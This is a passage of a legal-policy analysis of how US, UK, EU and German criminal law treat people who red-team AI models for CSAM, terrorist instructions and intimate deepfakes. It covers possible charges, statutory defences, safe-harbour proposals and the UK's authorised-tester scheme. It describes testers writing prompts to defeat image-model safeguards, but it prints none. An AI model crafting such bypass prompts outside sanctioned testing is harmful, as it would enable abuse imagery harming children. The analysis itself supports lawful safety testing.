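Suppose an engineer at an AI company in Chicago tests whether a new image model will refuse to make CSAM. Her manager has approved the test, and she runs it on the company's servers. The model returns four photorealistic images of a child engaging in sexually explicit conduct. As far as she knows, the child does not exist. She deletes the images within minutes and writes a report on how the safeguard failed.

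| Possible charge | Does it fit the facts? | Her defence |
|---|---|---|
| Production, section 2251 | Probably not, because no child took part | No minor was used |
| Possession, section 2252A | Yes, if the images look real | No actual minor; the fewer-than-three defence fails |
| Receipt, section 2252A | Perhaps, if the server sent the images to her computer | No actual minor |
| Production, section 1466A | Yes, if the images are obscene | No statutory defence |
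| Possession, section 1466A | Yes, if the images are obscene | The fewer-than-three defence fails, and *Anderegg* covers homes |
| Attempt | Perhaps, even if the model had refused | She did not intend to commit a crime |

The defence covers fewer than three images, so the tester cannot use it once she has possessed four, even if she deletes them quickly or deletes two first. If the model had produced only two, she could have used the defence against possession charges, but not against a charge of receipt or production, and she would have lost it by showing the images to her manager. Sending them to the colleague who has to repair the safeguard could also count as distribution, which carries a minimum sentence of five years.

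The statute requires a report to "a law enforcement agency". Companies normally send such reports to NCMEC, which is a private non-profit, so a careful tester would also contact the police or the FBI.

Her strongest defence under section 2252A is that nobody used an actual minor to make the pictures. But she cannot be sure of this, because a model sometimes reproduces a face from its training data. If a picture shows an identifiable child, she loses the defence even though she never asked for an image of that child. A prosecutor could also argue that an image "involves the use of a minor" if the model was trained on photographs of real abuse. The court in *Anderegg* did not consider that argument, because of the government's concession. Deleting the pictures also destroyed some of the evidence she would need.

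If the images are not obscene and show no real child, *Free Speech Coalition* should protect the tester. If they are obscene, the most serious charge is production under section 1466A, because neither statutory defence applies to it. She could argue that the images have serious scientific value as the results of a safety test. But the *Miller* test concerns the value of the work itself, and a jury might decide that the value lies in her report rather than in the images.

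The risk would remain even if the model refused, because attempting these crimes is also a crime. The production charge in that case's indictment, the Justice Department's *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (2024), includes an attempt. To prove an attempt, prosecutors generally have to show that a person intended to commit the crime and took a substantial step towards it. The engineer can say that she wanted the model to refuse. A prosecutor can answer that she wrote prompts to defeat the safeguards, so she intended them to work, and that her reason for doing so is only a motive. Her manager's approval might even suggest a conspiracy.

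A tester could also easily miss that section 2252A forbids soliciting material in a way that reflects a belief that it contains an obscene image of a minor. It is not obvious that a person can "solicit" something from a machine. If so, the engineer would have committed the offence as soon as she submitted her prompt, and she could not use the defence that no actual minor was used.

A prosecutor might well decline to charge a tester, but the uncertainty still deters testing. David Rust-Smith of Thorn said his organisation would do more red teaming if it knew which parts were legally risky (Mithani, 2025, *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*).

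### What providers must report and keep

Section 2258A requires a company that runs an online service to report any apparent CSAM offence it learns of on that service to NCMEC's CyberTipline as soon as reasonably possible. A company that knowingly fails to report faces a large fine, but the law does not require it to search for offences. Reportable offences include those in sections 2251 and 2252A but not those in section 1466A, so a company has no duty to report an obscene cartoon.

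After reporting, the provider must preserve the report's contents, including any images, for one year. The period was 90 days until Congress passed the REPORT Act in 2024. Riana Pfefferkorn and her Stanford colleagues had found that the evidence was often gone before police could pursue a case.

A provider can therefore lawfully hold CSAM for a year, but the law allows this so that the police can use what the provider has found and reported. This is not enough for testing, because the law gives an AI company no permission to create new images, run them through a model or train a classifier on them. The provider must also keep the number of employees with access to a minimum. A university laboratory that offers no online service to the public is usually not a provider, so it has no duty to preserve the images and no legal protection if it does.

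The duty to report can also apply to a company's own test. In the Chicago example, the company now knows of realistic images that appear to violate section 2252A. Its lawyers may conclude that it must report them to NCMEC and preserve them for a year. In that case the engineer should not have deleted them, even though prompt destruction is one of the two ways to qualify for the fewer-than-three defence.

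Child-safety organisations rely on partners to work around these limits. Rust-Smith told Mithani that when one of Thorn's detection models performs badly, his team has to wait for feedback from an organisation that is allowed to store and review CSAM. Engineers would normally make a change and try again immediately, so the wait slows their work.

### The case for a safe harbour

Pfefferkorn wants Congress to pass a narrow safe harbour that would let AI companies red-team their models for CSAM without fear of prosecution. She told Mithani that tens of millions of people use the major models every day and offenders can try any prompt they like, while the people whose job is to find the weaknesses work "with one hand tied behind their backs".

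A model still needs testing after its training data is cleaned, because it can combine what it has learnt. Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, told Mithani that after her team had filtered out about 94% of the training images of a concept such as children, a model could still produce a child wearing glasses.

Pfefferkorn suggested a short bill modelled on the REPORT Act, which fixed one specific problem and met almost no opposition. She made the case again in the *New York Times* after a scandal over sexual images made by Grok, xAI's chatbot. According to Newser's summary, she called for immediate hearings and pointed out that the government had protected honest computer-security researchers only after major attacks by Russian hackers.

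That protection came from a Justice Department policy, not from Congress. In 2022 the department announced that it would not charge people under the main federal hacking law for "good-faith security research". It could publish a similar policy, or a "comfort letter", for CSAM testing. This would be much quicker than passing a statute, and it would address the threat from federal prosecutors, whom testers fear most. But a later administration could withdraw it, and it would not bind state prosecutors or prevent the private lawsuits that section 2252A allows anyone harmed by an offence to bring.

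An executive order has the same weakness. President Trump revoked President Biden's orders on AI within days of taking office. One of those orders had led to a government report that called for more research on red teaming and described the legal barriers to doing it for CSAM.

The department could also make private agreements with individual companies. Pfefferkorn objects that this does not scale. It would also favour companies with well-connected lawyers, and outsiders might never learn what the department had allowed. A company's promise not to sue or ban testers, which helps in other kinds of AI research, cannot protect anyone from a criminal charge.

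A statute is the best of these options for testers because it would last and could protect them from both criminal charges and lawsuits, but it is also the slowest. A Justice Department policy could reduce the risk while Congress decides, though the department could easily withdraw it.

### Impostors and large companies

The most serious worry is that offenders would pose as safety testers. Someone caught with thousands of generated images could say that he was testing a model for weaknesses, and prosecutors would have to disprove it. Pfefferkorn proposes giving immunity only to people whom a particular company employs or has hired under a contract, so that nobody else could invent the excuse after being arrested. In Britain, the government instead authorises testers beforehand.

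Her condition would stop most impostors, but it would not stop an offender who gets a job on a testing team. A law could reduce that risk by requiring companies to record every test and limit who sees the results. The condition would also exclude independent researchers, who have no contract with the company but are often the most willing to publish unfavorable findings about its model.

The other objection is political. Pfefferkorn told Mithani that some people in Congress would rather punish large technology companies and see a safe harbour as a favour to them. She replied that the ability to generate CSAM is not a good business case for anyone and that the public benefits from safer models. Her reply is persuasive about the law's purpose but less so about who gains from it, because immunity tied to employment does mostly help companies that can afford a testing team.

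Some critics doubt that the law is the main obstacle. Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* supports Pfefferkorn's proposal but questions whether xAI wants Grok to be much safer, since the company advertises it as unfiltered. A safe harbour would not require companies to test, but it would remove their best excuse for not testing. Congress could also require any company that relies on the safe harbour to fix the problems it finds.

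### What companies and legislators have proposed

OpenAI supports a safe harbour in both state and federal law. Its *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (April 2026) asks states to protect good-faith efforts to detect and report CSAM, preserve evidence, and carry out safety research and red teaming. The protection would not cover negligent or reckless conduct. OpenAI also asks for clear federal protections for red teaming with images, in cooperation with the Justice Department.

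In the same document, OpenAI asks states to make it a crime to attempt to create CSAM with a prompt, even if a safeguard blocks the request. This would help police act against people who repeatedly probe a model, but the offence would also closely match what a red team does. A state that adopted this proposal without OpenAI's proposed safe harbour would leave testers worse off than before.

State laws matter because 45 states had banned AI-generated or computer-edited CSAM by August 2025, according to a count that OpenAI cites. Arkansas included an exemption for testing when it extended its ban. Digital Policy Alert's *Governor signed Bill to expand criminal offences* (2025) reports that the governor signed the bill on 22 April 2025 as Act 977.

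The Arkansas General Assembly's *House Bill 1877* (2025) includes an exemption for an "interactive computer service", a broad legal term for online services. The exemption covers computer-generated images that result from good-faith adversarial testing to prevent, detect or reduce the risk of AI systems making abuse imagery. The testing must take place in a controlled environment and in collaboration with an AI developer. Testing for personal or exploitative purposes is not exempt.

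These conditions address the fear of impostors roughly as Pfefferkorn suggests, and they have the same drawback of excluding researchers who test a company's model without its cooperation. It is also unclear whether an individual employee can rely on an exemption written for a "service". The legislature added the exemption to two offences but not to a third in the same bill, electronic facilitation of child sexual abuse, which also mentions computer-generated images. Most importantly, Arkansas cannot exempt anyone from federal law, so the Chicago engineer would face the same federal charges if she moved to Little Rock.

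In New York, OpenAI backed a bill by Assembly Member Alex Bores and Senator Michelle Hinchey. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Support* describes it as a response to people who use AI to make and spread CSAM, and praises it for promoting cooperation between technology companies, the police and advocacy groups. The bill, A3997 in the Assembly and S3174 in the Senate, is in the 2025–26 session and lapses at the end of December 2026 unless it becomes law. Meanwhile, New York has created a similar crime through its 2025 state budget, which made it a felony to create, possess or share digitally generated CSAM, according to Newsday.

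The main federal bill on AI developers and CSAM covers training data and would not protect model testing. Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim introduced the *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025* in July 2025. It would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) one year to publish a voluntary framework for finding, removing and reporting CSAM in datasets scraped from the web. Developers and data collectors who followed the framework would be immune from lawsuits over that work, unless they acted with gross negligence, recklessness or malice.

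The bill would have helped an organisation in LAION's position, which had to clean a large collection without clear rules. But it refers to lawsuits and does not mention criminal charges, so even a company that cleaned its data exactly as NIST advised would still depend on prosecutors choosing not to charge it. LegiList's *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025* (2025) shows no action since the bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

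Congress has moved faster on punishment. In December 2025 the Senate unanimously passed Senator Cornyn's ENFORCE Act, which would give people who create or distribute CSAM with AI the same penalties as other CSAM offenders, according to *Cornyn, Blumenthal, Lee, Kennedy Bill to Prosecute AI-Generated CSAM Passes Senate Unanimously* (2025), from Cornyn's office. Without an exemption for testing, a tester whom a prosecutor decides to charge would also face the heavier penalties.

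## How would authorised testing work in Britain, and what does the EU allow?

The British law that lets ministers authorise testers passed in April 2026, but it does not yet protect any testers. They still have to rely on older defences, which Parliament wrote mainly for police, lawyers and people who receive unwanted pictures.

### The older law and the lecturer who claimed to be doing research

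The Protection of Children Act 1978, which applies in England and Wales, makes it a crime to take, make, distribute or show an indecent photograph of a child, or to hold one in order to distribute or show it. The maximum sentence is ten years. In 1994 Parliament extended the Act to "pseudo-photographs", meaning images made by any means that look like photographs. It is therefore illegal to make a realistic, indecent AI image of a child, even if the child does not exist. Under the Criminal Justice Act 1988, possession alone carries up to five years in prison, and a 2009 Act bans possession of some drawings and cartoons of children, which it calls "prohibited images".

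In Britain, prosecutors need to prove only that a picture is indecent, not that it is obscene, and keeping it at home is no defence. Gullon-Scott (2026), in *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive*, contrasts this with the American ruling in *Anderegg*, which rests on constitutional protections that have no real counterpart in Britain.

A person who distributes, shows or possesses an indecent image has a defence if they can prove a "legitimate reason". This defence does not cover making an image, which is what a tester does when a model complies with a prompt. In *R v Bowden* (1999), the Court of Appeal held that even downloading or printing an indecent photograph counts as making one.

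The High Court considered whether research could be a legitimate reason in *Atkins v DPP* (2000). Antony Atkins, a university lecturer, had viewed indecent photographs of children online and said he was doing academic research. He had saved some of the pictures deliberately, and his browser had stored others automatically. The court held that he did not possess the automatic copies, because he had not known about them, but that saving a picture deliberately counted as making it.

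The judges accepted that research can be a legitimate reason for possession, depending on the facts. They said the main question was whether the defendant was a genuine researcher with no alternative to holding the material, or someone with an unhealthy interest using research as a pretext. They told courts to approach such claims with some scepticism, and Atkins's own claim failed.

An AI tester with an employer, a written plan and a secure laboratory would look much more convincing than Atkins did. But she would have to show that she had no alternative, which will become harder if researchers develop good tests that produce no images. Even if she succeeded, her defence would cover only keeping and showing the images.

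The defence for making an image is narrower. The defendant must prove that making it was necessary to prevent, detect or investigate crime, or for criminal proceedings. The intelligence agencies and Ofcom, the communications regulator, have their own defences. IWF analysts copy abuse images every day to get them removed. They work under a memorandum in which prosecutors and police chiefs explain how they will treat people who handle images for this purpose.

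A tester could reasonably argue that finding a model's weaknesses prevents crime. But she would be making that argument after her arrest, and a court might decide that she did not need to create new abuse images because she could have tested something else.

AISI wrote that creating or possessing CSAM was "currently illegal in all contexts", which is too strong, since hotlines and the police lawfully do both. In the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), which explained the new law to Parliament, the Home Office wrote more carefully that companies are "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" if they test for CSAM. Few company lawyers would approve a test based on the older defences, so the practical effect is much the same as a ban.

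### New offences for image-generators and guidance

The Crime and Policing Act 2026, which received Royal Assent on 29 April, creates an offence aimed at tools for making CSAM. Previously, the law punished people for the images but not for a model specialised to produce them. The UK government's factsheet on the new offences, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), describes offenders who train ordinary AI models on abuse images or on pictures of one particular child and sell the results. The IWF found one web page that linked to models of 128 named victims.

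Section 72 makes it an offence in England and Wales to make or adapt a "thing" for use in creating CSAM, or to possess, supply or offer to supply such a thing. The Act calls this a "CSA image-generator", and it can be a program, a service or any information in electronic form. The maximum sentence is five years. Sections 73 and 74 create matching offences in Northern Ireland and Scotland, although the Scottish offence does not cover tools that make only drawings and cartoons.

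People who possess or supply an image-generator have a defence if they can prove that they did not know what it was and had no cause to suspect it. Anyone may also argue that they acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime. They need not prove that the act was necessary, as they would under the equivalent defence for making an image. There is no general "legitimate reason" defence.

A website that hosts models commits no offence by storing a user's file if it did not know the file was an image-generator and promptly removes it on finding out. A company's directors and managers can be guilty along with the company if they agreed to the offence or knowingly tolerated it. The English offence also applies to what British nationals and companies do overseas.

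Section 75 extends the offence of possessing a "paedophile manual" to cover guides to making CSAM with AI. The offence has existed in England, Wales and Northern Ireland since 2015 and applies to any item that contains advice or guidance about abusing children sexually. It covered guidance on taking indecent photographs of real children but not on making pseudo-photographs, so it generally excluded AI guides. Section 76 creates the offence in Scotland, which had no equivalent. The maximum sentence is three years, and a person who can prove a legitimate reason for having the item has a defence.

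### Could prompts or model weights be illegal?

A file of red-team prompts could fall under both offences. An "item" in the guidance offence is anything that records information, so a text file qualifies. A bare prompt is an instruction to a machine, so a court might not regard it as advice or guidance to a person. But red teams also record which prompts worked, on which model and after which changes. That record looks much more like guidance, because an offender could follow it. The tester would then need to prove a legitimate reason, and a court would probably ask the same sceptical questions as in *Atkins*.

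The image-generator offence is more worrying for testers because its wording is broad. A prompt written to bypass a model's safeguards and produce CSAM is information in electronic form, and on a literal reading it was made for "facilitating the creation of" CSAM. The tester can argue that she made it to measure the safeguards. Parliament was clearly thinking of specialised models, and a court may well read the section more narrowly.

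Model weights are easier to classify. Section 72 is meant for models such as a LoRA adapter trained to produce CSAM, not for a general-purpose image model that happens to be able to, because the offence depends on what whoever made or adapted the model intended it for. The UK government states in its factsheet that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers", but the factsheet does not bind the courts.

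The difficult cases lie between these two. Someone may train an adapter on lawful pornography, and someone else may combine it with another adapter to make images of children. The first person did not make the adapter for that purpose, but the second may have adapted it for that purpose. A researcher who downloads thousands of adapters to study them will probably collect some illegal ones. If her study was meant to find them, she could hardly claim that she had no cause to suspect she had collected any.

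The engineer in Chicago, whose model returned four realistic images, would face different charges if she ran the same test in London without authorisation, regardless of how many images the model returned.

| What she does | Possible charge | Her defence |
|---|---|---|
| Generates the images | Making, 1978 Act | Making them was necessary to prevent, detect or investigate crime |
| Keeps them | Possession, 1988 Act | Legitimate reason |
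| Shows them to the colleague who repairs the safeguard | Showing, 1978 Act | Legitimate reason |
| Records which prompts worked | Possessing guidance, once section 75 is in force | Legitimate reason |
| Trains an adapter to see whether the safeguard survives | Making an image-generator, once section 72 is in force | She acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime |

### The technology testing defence

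Section 111 of the Act lets the Secretary of State make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to a list of offences while they carry out "technology testing activities". The tester's purpose must be to investigate whether somebody made or adapted a technology to create prohibited material, or to test whether anyone could use it to do so. A charity could therefore examine a suspicious adapter, and a developer could check its own general-purpose model before release.

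The definition includes acts done "in connection with" a test. This should allow a tester to store the outputs and show them to the engineers who need them. It is less clear that she could use them to train a classifier, because the purpose would be to detect images rather than to find out what a model can create. If the regulations do not settle this, authorised testers may have to delete the examples that classifier developers most need.

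Section 112 lists the offences, naming 12 provisions for England and Wales, including those on making, sharing and possessing indecent images of children, the new image-generator offence and the manual offence. It also covers extreme pornography and fake intimate images of adults. An earlier version of the bill allowed tests only for CSAM image-generators. In *L Hanson to L Davies of Gower*, a letter to another peer, the Home Office minister Lord Hanson explained that the wider version would also let testers check whether a system gives advice on grooming children. The defence could therefore protect people who test chatbots as well as image models.

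The list of offences in section 112 has gaps. In October 2026 the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gave police guidance on four new sections of the Sexual Offences Act, 66I to 66L, which deal with "nudification" tools. Section 112 covers the offence of creating a fake intimate image of an adult, but not the offences in those four sections. An authorised tester could therefore prompt a model for such an image, but might still commit an offence by adapting the model to find out whether it would work as a nudification tool. Section 112 also omits terrorism offences. Ministers can add to the list if Parliament approves.

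Most of the details will be in the regulations. They may:

- attach conditions to an authorisation, or let the Secretary of State set them case by case;
- allow the Secretary of State to change, suspend or withdraw an authorisation;
- create criminal offences for breaking the conditions, punishable only with a fine;
- charge testers fees to cover the cost of authorising and monitoring them.

The Act permits all of these but does not require them. Lord Hanson promised "strict mandatory operational safeguards" when he presented the clauses to the House of Lords, according to Parliament's official record, Hansard's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025). AISI has said that it and the Home Office will consult industry, charities, the police and academics on the conditions. The conditions are meant to prevent leaks, limit what testers do and protect the testers' wellbeing.

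The regulations also need to specify what happens to a tester who breaks a condition. She might pay a fine and keep her defence to the main offences, or she might lose the defence altogether, in which case a mistake in storing a file could expose her to a charge that carries ten years in prison. Before they apply, companies will want to know which of these would happen and whether an organisation's authorisation protects each employee and contractor.

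Both Houses of Parliament must vote to approve the regulations, because the regulations create a defence to serious crimes and may create new offences. Parliament will not vote on who becomes an authorised tester. The UK government defended this in its memorandum by calling each authorisation "essentially a contractual or regulatory process" and arguing that ministers must be able to approve new testers quickly. Acting without a vote is sensible for technical conditions, which will change as models do, but it also means that ministers could authorise or drop a tester with little public scrutiny unless the regulations require them to publish a list of testers.

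The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* names AI developers and charities such as the IWF as likely testers. The memorandum adds that ministers could authorise someone inside a government department. AISI expects only "a small number of organisations" to do the testing. Unlike the exemption in Arkansas, the Act does not require a tester to work with the model's developer, so ministers could authorise a university laboratory to test a company's model even if the company did not want it tested.

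Authorising testers in advance makes it hard for an offender to pose as one, but it means ministers decide who may look for a model's faults. Fees could also keep out charities and universities, which earn nothing from the tests.

A British authorisation cannot protect anyone from foreign law. An American company could have its London office authorised, but the engineers there could not safely send the images to colleagues in California, where receiving or distributing them might be a federal crime. The company would have to send descriptions or scores instead, or repair the model in London.

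### What was in force by December 2026

Under section 255 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, sections 111 and 112 came into force on 29 June 2026, two months after Royal Assent. This only gave ministers the power to make regulations and did not give testers a defence. By early December, there was no public sign of draft regulations, an open consultation or any authorisation.

Three authorities decide when the new offences start: the Home Secretary for sections 72 and 75, the Scottish government for the Scottish offences, and Northern Ireland's justice department for section 73. On 25 August 2026, the official text of the Act still marked all of them as not in force. Some other offences in the Act have started since then, including several on pornography on 6 November (IBTimes UK's *UK Criminalises Possession of Certain Porn Images Today* (2026)), so a tester should check the latest commencement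 regulations before relying on the August text.

If the image-generator and guidance offences come into force before the testing regulations, people who examine suspicious adapters or keep records of successful prompts will face more legal risk than they did before the Act. Ministers could avoid this by bringing the offences and the defence into force on the same day.

### Should testing be compulsory?

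The Act allows some organisations to test but doesn't require anyone to. When the government announced the plan in November 2025, Technology Secretary Liz Kendall said it would "ensure AI systems can be made safe at the source" (the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*). Rani Govender of the children's charity NSPCC welcomed the plan but said testing should be mandatory, so that child safety becomes part of product design (Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing*).

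Govender's argument is strong where companies have little reason to test their models. A developer that finds its model can make CSAM has to delay the release and pay to fix it, while a competitor that never tested can release at once. Existing law may not offset this disadvantage. In the Lords debate, Baroness Doocey cited Jonathan Hall, who reviews Britain's terrorism laws. In his view, AI chatbots do not trigger platforms' duties on illegal content because the law does not treat a chatbot as having intent.

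The government has rejected compulsory testing of advanced AI in general. In December 2026 Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds told the BBC that Britain could lose access to overseas technology if it alone required independent tests (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026). His argument is weaker for CSAM, which he was not discussing. A developer might keep a model out of Britain to avoid a long, open-ended examination, but a test for one kind of output that is illegal in most countries would be a much smaller burden.

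One stronger objection to an immediate duty is that Parliament cannot sensibly require companies to run a test that is still a crime for them to run, so the regulations have to come first. Another is that if ministers authorise only a few testers, those testers would need enough staff to examine every new model, or releases would have to wait. AISI also points out that checks on a model before release cannot prevent all misuse, especially when people can download the weights and alter them. A duty would be most effective for companies that keep control of their models and would do little about adapters that offenders train at home.

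### The EU's ban and its unfinished directive

The EU has banned certain AI systems but has not created a scheme for testers. Its AI Act has prohibited "nudification" apps since 2 December 2026, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The ban also covers AI-generated CSAM. The EU added the ban through the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that came into force in July. Companies that break the AI Act's prohibitions can be fined up to 35 million euros or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

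The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a system goes on the market or into service, except for tests in real-world conditions. A developer that tests an unreleased model in its own laboratory should therefore not breach the ban, but it still has to obey national criminal law. The exemption does not clearly cover an outside researcher who tests a model after its release.

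The ban gives companies a new reason to find out what their models can do, without making it any safer for them to check.

A 2011 EU directive against child sexual abuse requires member countries to make it a crime to produce, distribute or possess CSAM "without right". CSAM here includes realistic images of children who do not exist. According to the preamble, "without right" lets countries provide a defence for medical, scientific or similar purposes. A country could therefore protect AI testers without waiting for the EU, but the directive does not oblige it to.

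The Commission proposed a replacement for the 2011 directive in February 2024, partly to deal with AI-generated material and manuals on abuse. The European Parliament adopted its position in June 2025 and then had to negotiate a final text with the member states' governments. The Commission's proposal would protect organisations that act in the public interest against child sexual abuse, if a national authority has approved them. The Commission had hotlines in mind, and the protection would not obviously cover a company that creates new images. Even after the EU adopts a new directive, countries will need time to write it into their own laws, so the 2011 rules will matter for a while.

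### Germany's exemptions

German law comes closer to accommodating testers, although it was not written for them. Section 184b of the criminal code covers sexual content involving children under 14, and a neighbouring section covers those aged 14 to 17. Possessing such content carries three months to five years in prison if it shows a real or realistic event, and a photorealistic AI image counts as realistic.

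Subsection 5 exempts possession, and supplying the content to another person, if the act serves solely to carry out one of these lawfully:

- a task of the state;
- a task under an agreement with a competent state body;
- an official or professional duty.

The exemption does not cover production, but section 184b punishes production only if the content shows an actual event or the person intends to distribute it. On a plain reading, a tester who generates a fictional image and keeps it in the laboratory has not committed the production offence, though she has committed the possession offence unless the exemption applies. In Britain, by contrast, making an image is the act with the weakest defence.

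A German tester would still run some risk. If the model reproduced a photograph of real abuse from its training data, she might have produced content that shows an actual event. Prosecutors would have to prove intent, but under German law it can be enough that a person foresaw a result and accepted it. A tester looking for memorised images has foreseen that the model might produce one.

It is also uncertain whether testing a model counts as a "professional duty". The phrase fits lawyers, doctors and expert witnesses, whose work sometimes requires them to handle such images. A court may not accept that a company can create the duty by putting it in a job description, because the exemption would then protect almost anyone with a cooperative employer.

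An agreement with a state body would be much safer. Like a British authorisation, it would let the authority know who was testing and set conditions, and Germany could sign one without a new law. The agreement could not authorise the production of content that shows real abuse, so it would suit tests of what a model can invent better than tests of what it has memorised.

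## What does the law say about extremist, intimate and weapons-related material?

The law gives researchers more room with most other dangerous material than with CSAM. Britain punishes possession of terrorist instructions but accepts academic research as an excuse. British offences on intimate images of adults depend mainly on consent, while the main American federal offence depends on publication. American rules on dangerous pathogens cover the organism but not its genetic sequence. A company that tests one model for all these harms therefore needs different precautions for each kind of data.

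### Terrorist instructions and propaganda

Section 58 of Britain's *Terrorism Act 2000* makes it a crime, with a maximum sentence of 15 years, to collect, record or possess information likely to be useful to someone committing or preparing an act of terrorism. Since April 2019, viewing such information online has also been an offence, even if the viewer saves nothing. The Home Office's *Post-legislative scrutiny of the Counter-Terrorism and Border Security Act 2019* (2025) explains that the older wording covered downloads but not a streamed video.

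According to the 2010 judgment in *R v AY*, published by The National Archives, the offence covers only documents of practical use to a terrorist "rather than of general use to any person". A bomb-making manual meets this test, but a railway timetable does not. The defendant must also know that they have the document and know what kind of information it contains.

Prosecutors do not have to show that a defendant charged under section 58 had a terrorist purpose. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held this in *Regina v G; Regina v J* (2009), where one defendant had drawn up plans in prison to bomb an army centre and said he did it to upset the prison officers. More recently, as the terrorism-law reviewer Jonathan Hall points out in *The Terrorism Acts in 2024* (2026), the man who murdered three children in Southport was convicted under section 58 of having an Al Qaeda manual,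 although his attack was not a terrorist one.

A person with a "reasonable excuse" has a defence, and in 2019 Parliament listed some examples, including journalism and academic research. A Home Office circular, *004/2019* (2019), explains that the defendant only has to produce enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove the excuse beyond reasonable doubt. This is much more favourable to researchers than British law on CSAM, under which the defendant has to prove a legitimate reason.

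A university team studying terrorist manuals fits the wording of the excuse well. A company's red team is less certain to qualify, because its work may not count as academic. The list of excuses is not exhaustive, so the company can argue that safety testing is also a reasonable excuse, but a jury would decide. The testing defence in the Crime and Policing Act would not help, because it does not cover terrorism offences.

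Records made before the work starts would make either excuse more convincing. The University of Edinburgh's *Counter terrorism and security* strongly advises staff and students to get ethics approval before they open extremist material, and to keep the material in the university's secure storage. A company could copy both steps.

Some lawyers think the defence is still too weak. *(Un)reasonable excuses*, an article on two recent cases, argues that such a broad and vague offence needs a wider defence, based on the type of activity rather than the particular act. That would help testers, because a court could recognise red teaming as lawful without examining each tester's reasons.

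A tester's legal position also depends on what she asks a chatbot for. Hall (2025), in *The Terrorism Acts in 2023*, concluded that a private conversation with a chatbot breaks no law on terrorist propaganda, however inflammatory the prompts. Nobody else receives the content, and encouraging a machine to commit terrorism is not a crime. A tester can therefore check whether a model will praise an attack. If the model gives practical advice on carrying one out, section 58 applies to the answer as it would to a manual, and she needs a reasonable excuse.

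Hall also thinks section 58 can cover a model itself if somebody has specially adapted it to give attack-planning information, but not an ordinary general-purpose model. This matters for a common test in which engineers retrain a model to see how it could be misused. Training it to stop refusing requests probably does not make it a terrorist document, but training it on attack manuals might.

The research excuse covers collecting, viewing and possessing the information. Sharing it can be a separate offence under the Terrorism Act 2006, which forbids spreading terrorist publications if the person intends to encourage terrorism or is reckless about whether they will. Sending a manual to a colleague in a locked laboratory is unlikely to break this law, but posting a benchmark full of manuals where anyone can download it is much riskier.

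Nobody has a general duty to report a terrorist document, but section 38B of the 2000 Act makes it an offence not to tell the authorities about attack plans. Hall describes two women convicted of this in 2024. A user's chat log might contain a real person's plan, unlike an answer that a model invents during a test, so a company that collects real conversations for its evaluations needs a way to report such cases to the police.

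### Intimate images of adults

British law has moved from punishing people who share intimate images to punishing those who make them. Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026), a law firm's summary, traces the change through three Acts:

- The Online Safety Act 2023 made it an offence to share intimate images without consent, or threaten to, and included deepfakes.
- The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it an offence to create an explicit deepfake of an adult without consent, or to ask someone for one.
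- The Crime and Policing Act 2026 added offences for supplying "nudification" tools and for secretly copying some intimate images.

None of these offences makes it a crime merely to have an intimate image of an adult. But a tester in London who asks a model for a nude picture of a named actress may commit a crime as soon as the model generates it, even if the tester never shows it to anyone. The creation offence has no explicit exception for research, although the testing defence will cover authorised testers once ministers make the regulations.

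The company could also be liable if a senior manager takes part in an unlawful test. Kingsley Napley notes that the 2026 Act makes a company guilty of any crime that a senior manager commits while acting within their authority.

Testers can avoid most of this risk by using pictures of adults who have agreed to it. For example, a developer can use photographs of volunteers to test whether its model will undress people. Invented faces are also safer than real ones. Testers cannot rely on consent for CSAM, because a child cannot give it.

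Under the main US federal offence, in the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), anyone who knowingly publishes an intimate image of an identifiable adult online without consent faces up to two years in prison. Creating or keeping the image is not an offence under this Act. The offence covers real pictures and "digital forgeries", meaning fakes that a reasonable person could not tell from real pictures. The publisher must intend or cause harm, and the Act exempts pictures of public concern and those showing what the person had willingly exposed in public.

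The Act also exempts disclosures made reasonably and in good faith for a "legitimate medical, scientific, or education purpose". This should protect a tester who sends a few outputs to the engineer fixing the safeguard. It is less likely to protect a laboratory that posts thousands of outputs on a public website, because a court could question whether other researchers needed the pictures themselves.

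Under the Act, consent to the creation of an image does not count as consent to its publication. A laboratory that wants to generate pictures of volunteers and release them as a dataset therefore needs the volunteers' permission for both.

Lawsuits are a separate risk. A 2022 federal law lets people sue over the disclosure of real intimate images. *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery*, from the National Association of Attorneys General, describes whether that law covers AI forgeries as unsettled. The TAKE IT DOWN Act does not expressly give victims a right to sue. State laws differ and can be stricter than federal law.

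Neither country's intimate-image law requires a tester to report what a model produces. Both require platforms to remove images within 48 hours of a valid complaint, although the British requirement, in the 2026 Act, applies only once it is in force.

### Extreme pornography

Possessing extreme pornography is a crime in England and Wales under the Criminal Justice and Immigration Act 2008, even if it shows only adults. The offence covers realistic, explicit pictures of certain acts, such as rape and life-threatening violence. An AI image counts if a reasonable person would think the people in it were real. Whether an image is pornographic depends on its apparent purpose, so a tester cannot avoid liability by saying she generated it for a safety report.

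She can still defend herself by proving a "legitimate reason" for having the image. The Act does not mention research, and she would have to persuade a court that she needed to keep the image.

The Crime and Policing Act added offences on pornography that shows strangulation, incest themes or adults roleplaying as children. A company that collected pornography years ago to train a content filter may therefore hold pictures that were legal when it downloaded them but are now illegal. It needs to check old collections as well as new outputs.

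American federal law has no general equivalent. Obscenity laws mainly punish people who distribute or sell such material, so a company's main risk comes from sending obscene test outputs across state lines.

### Pathogens and their genetic sequences

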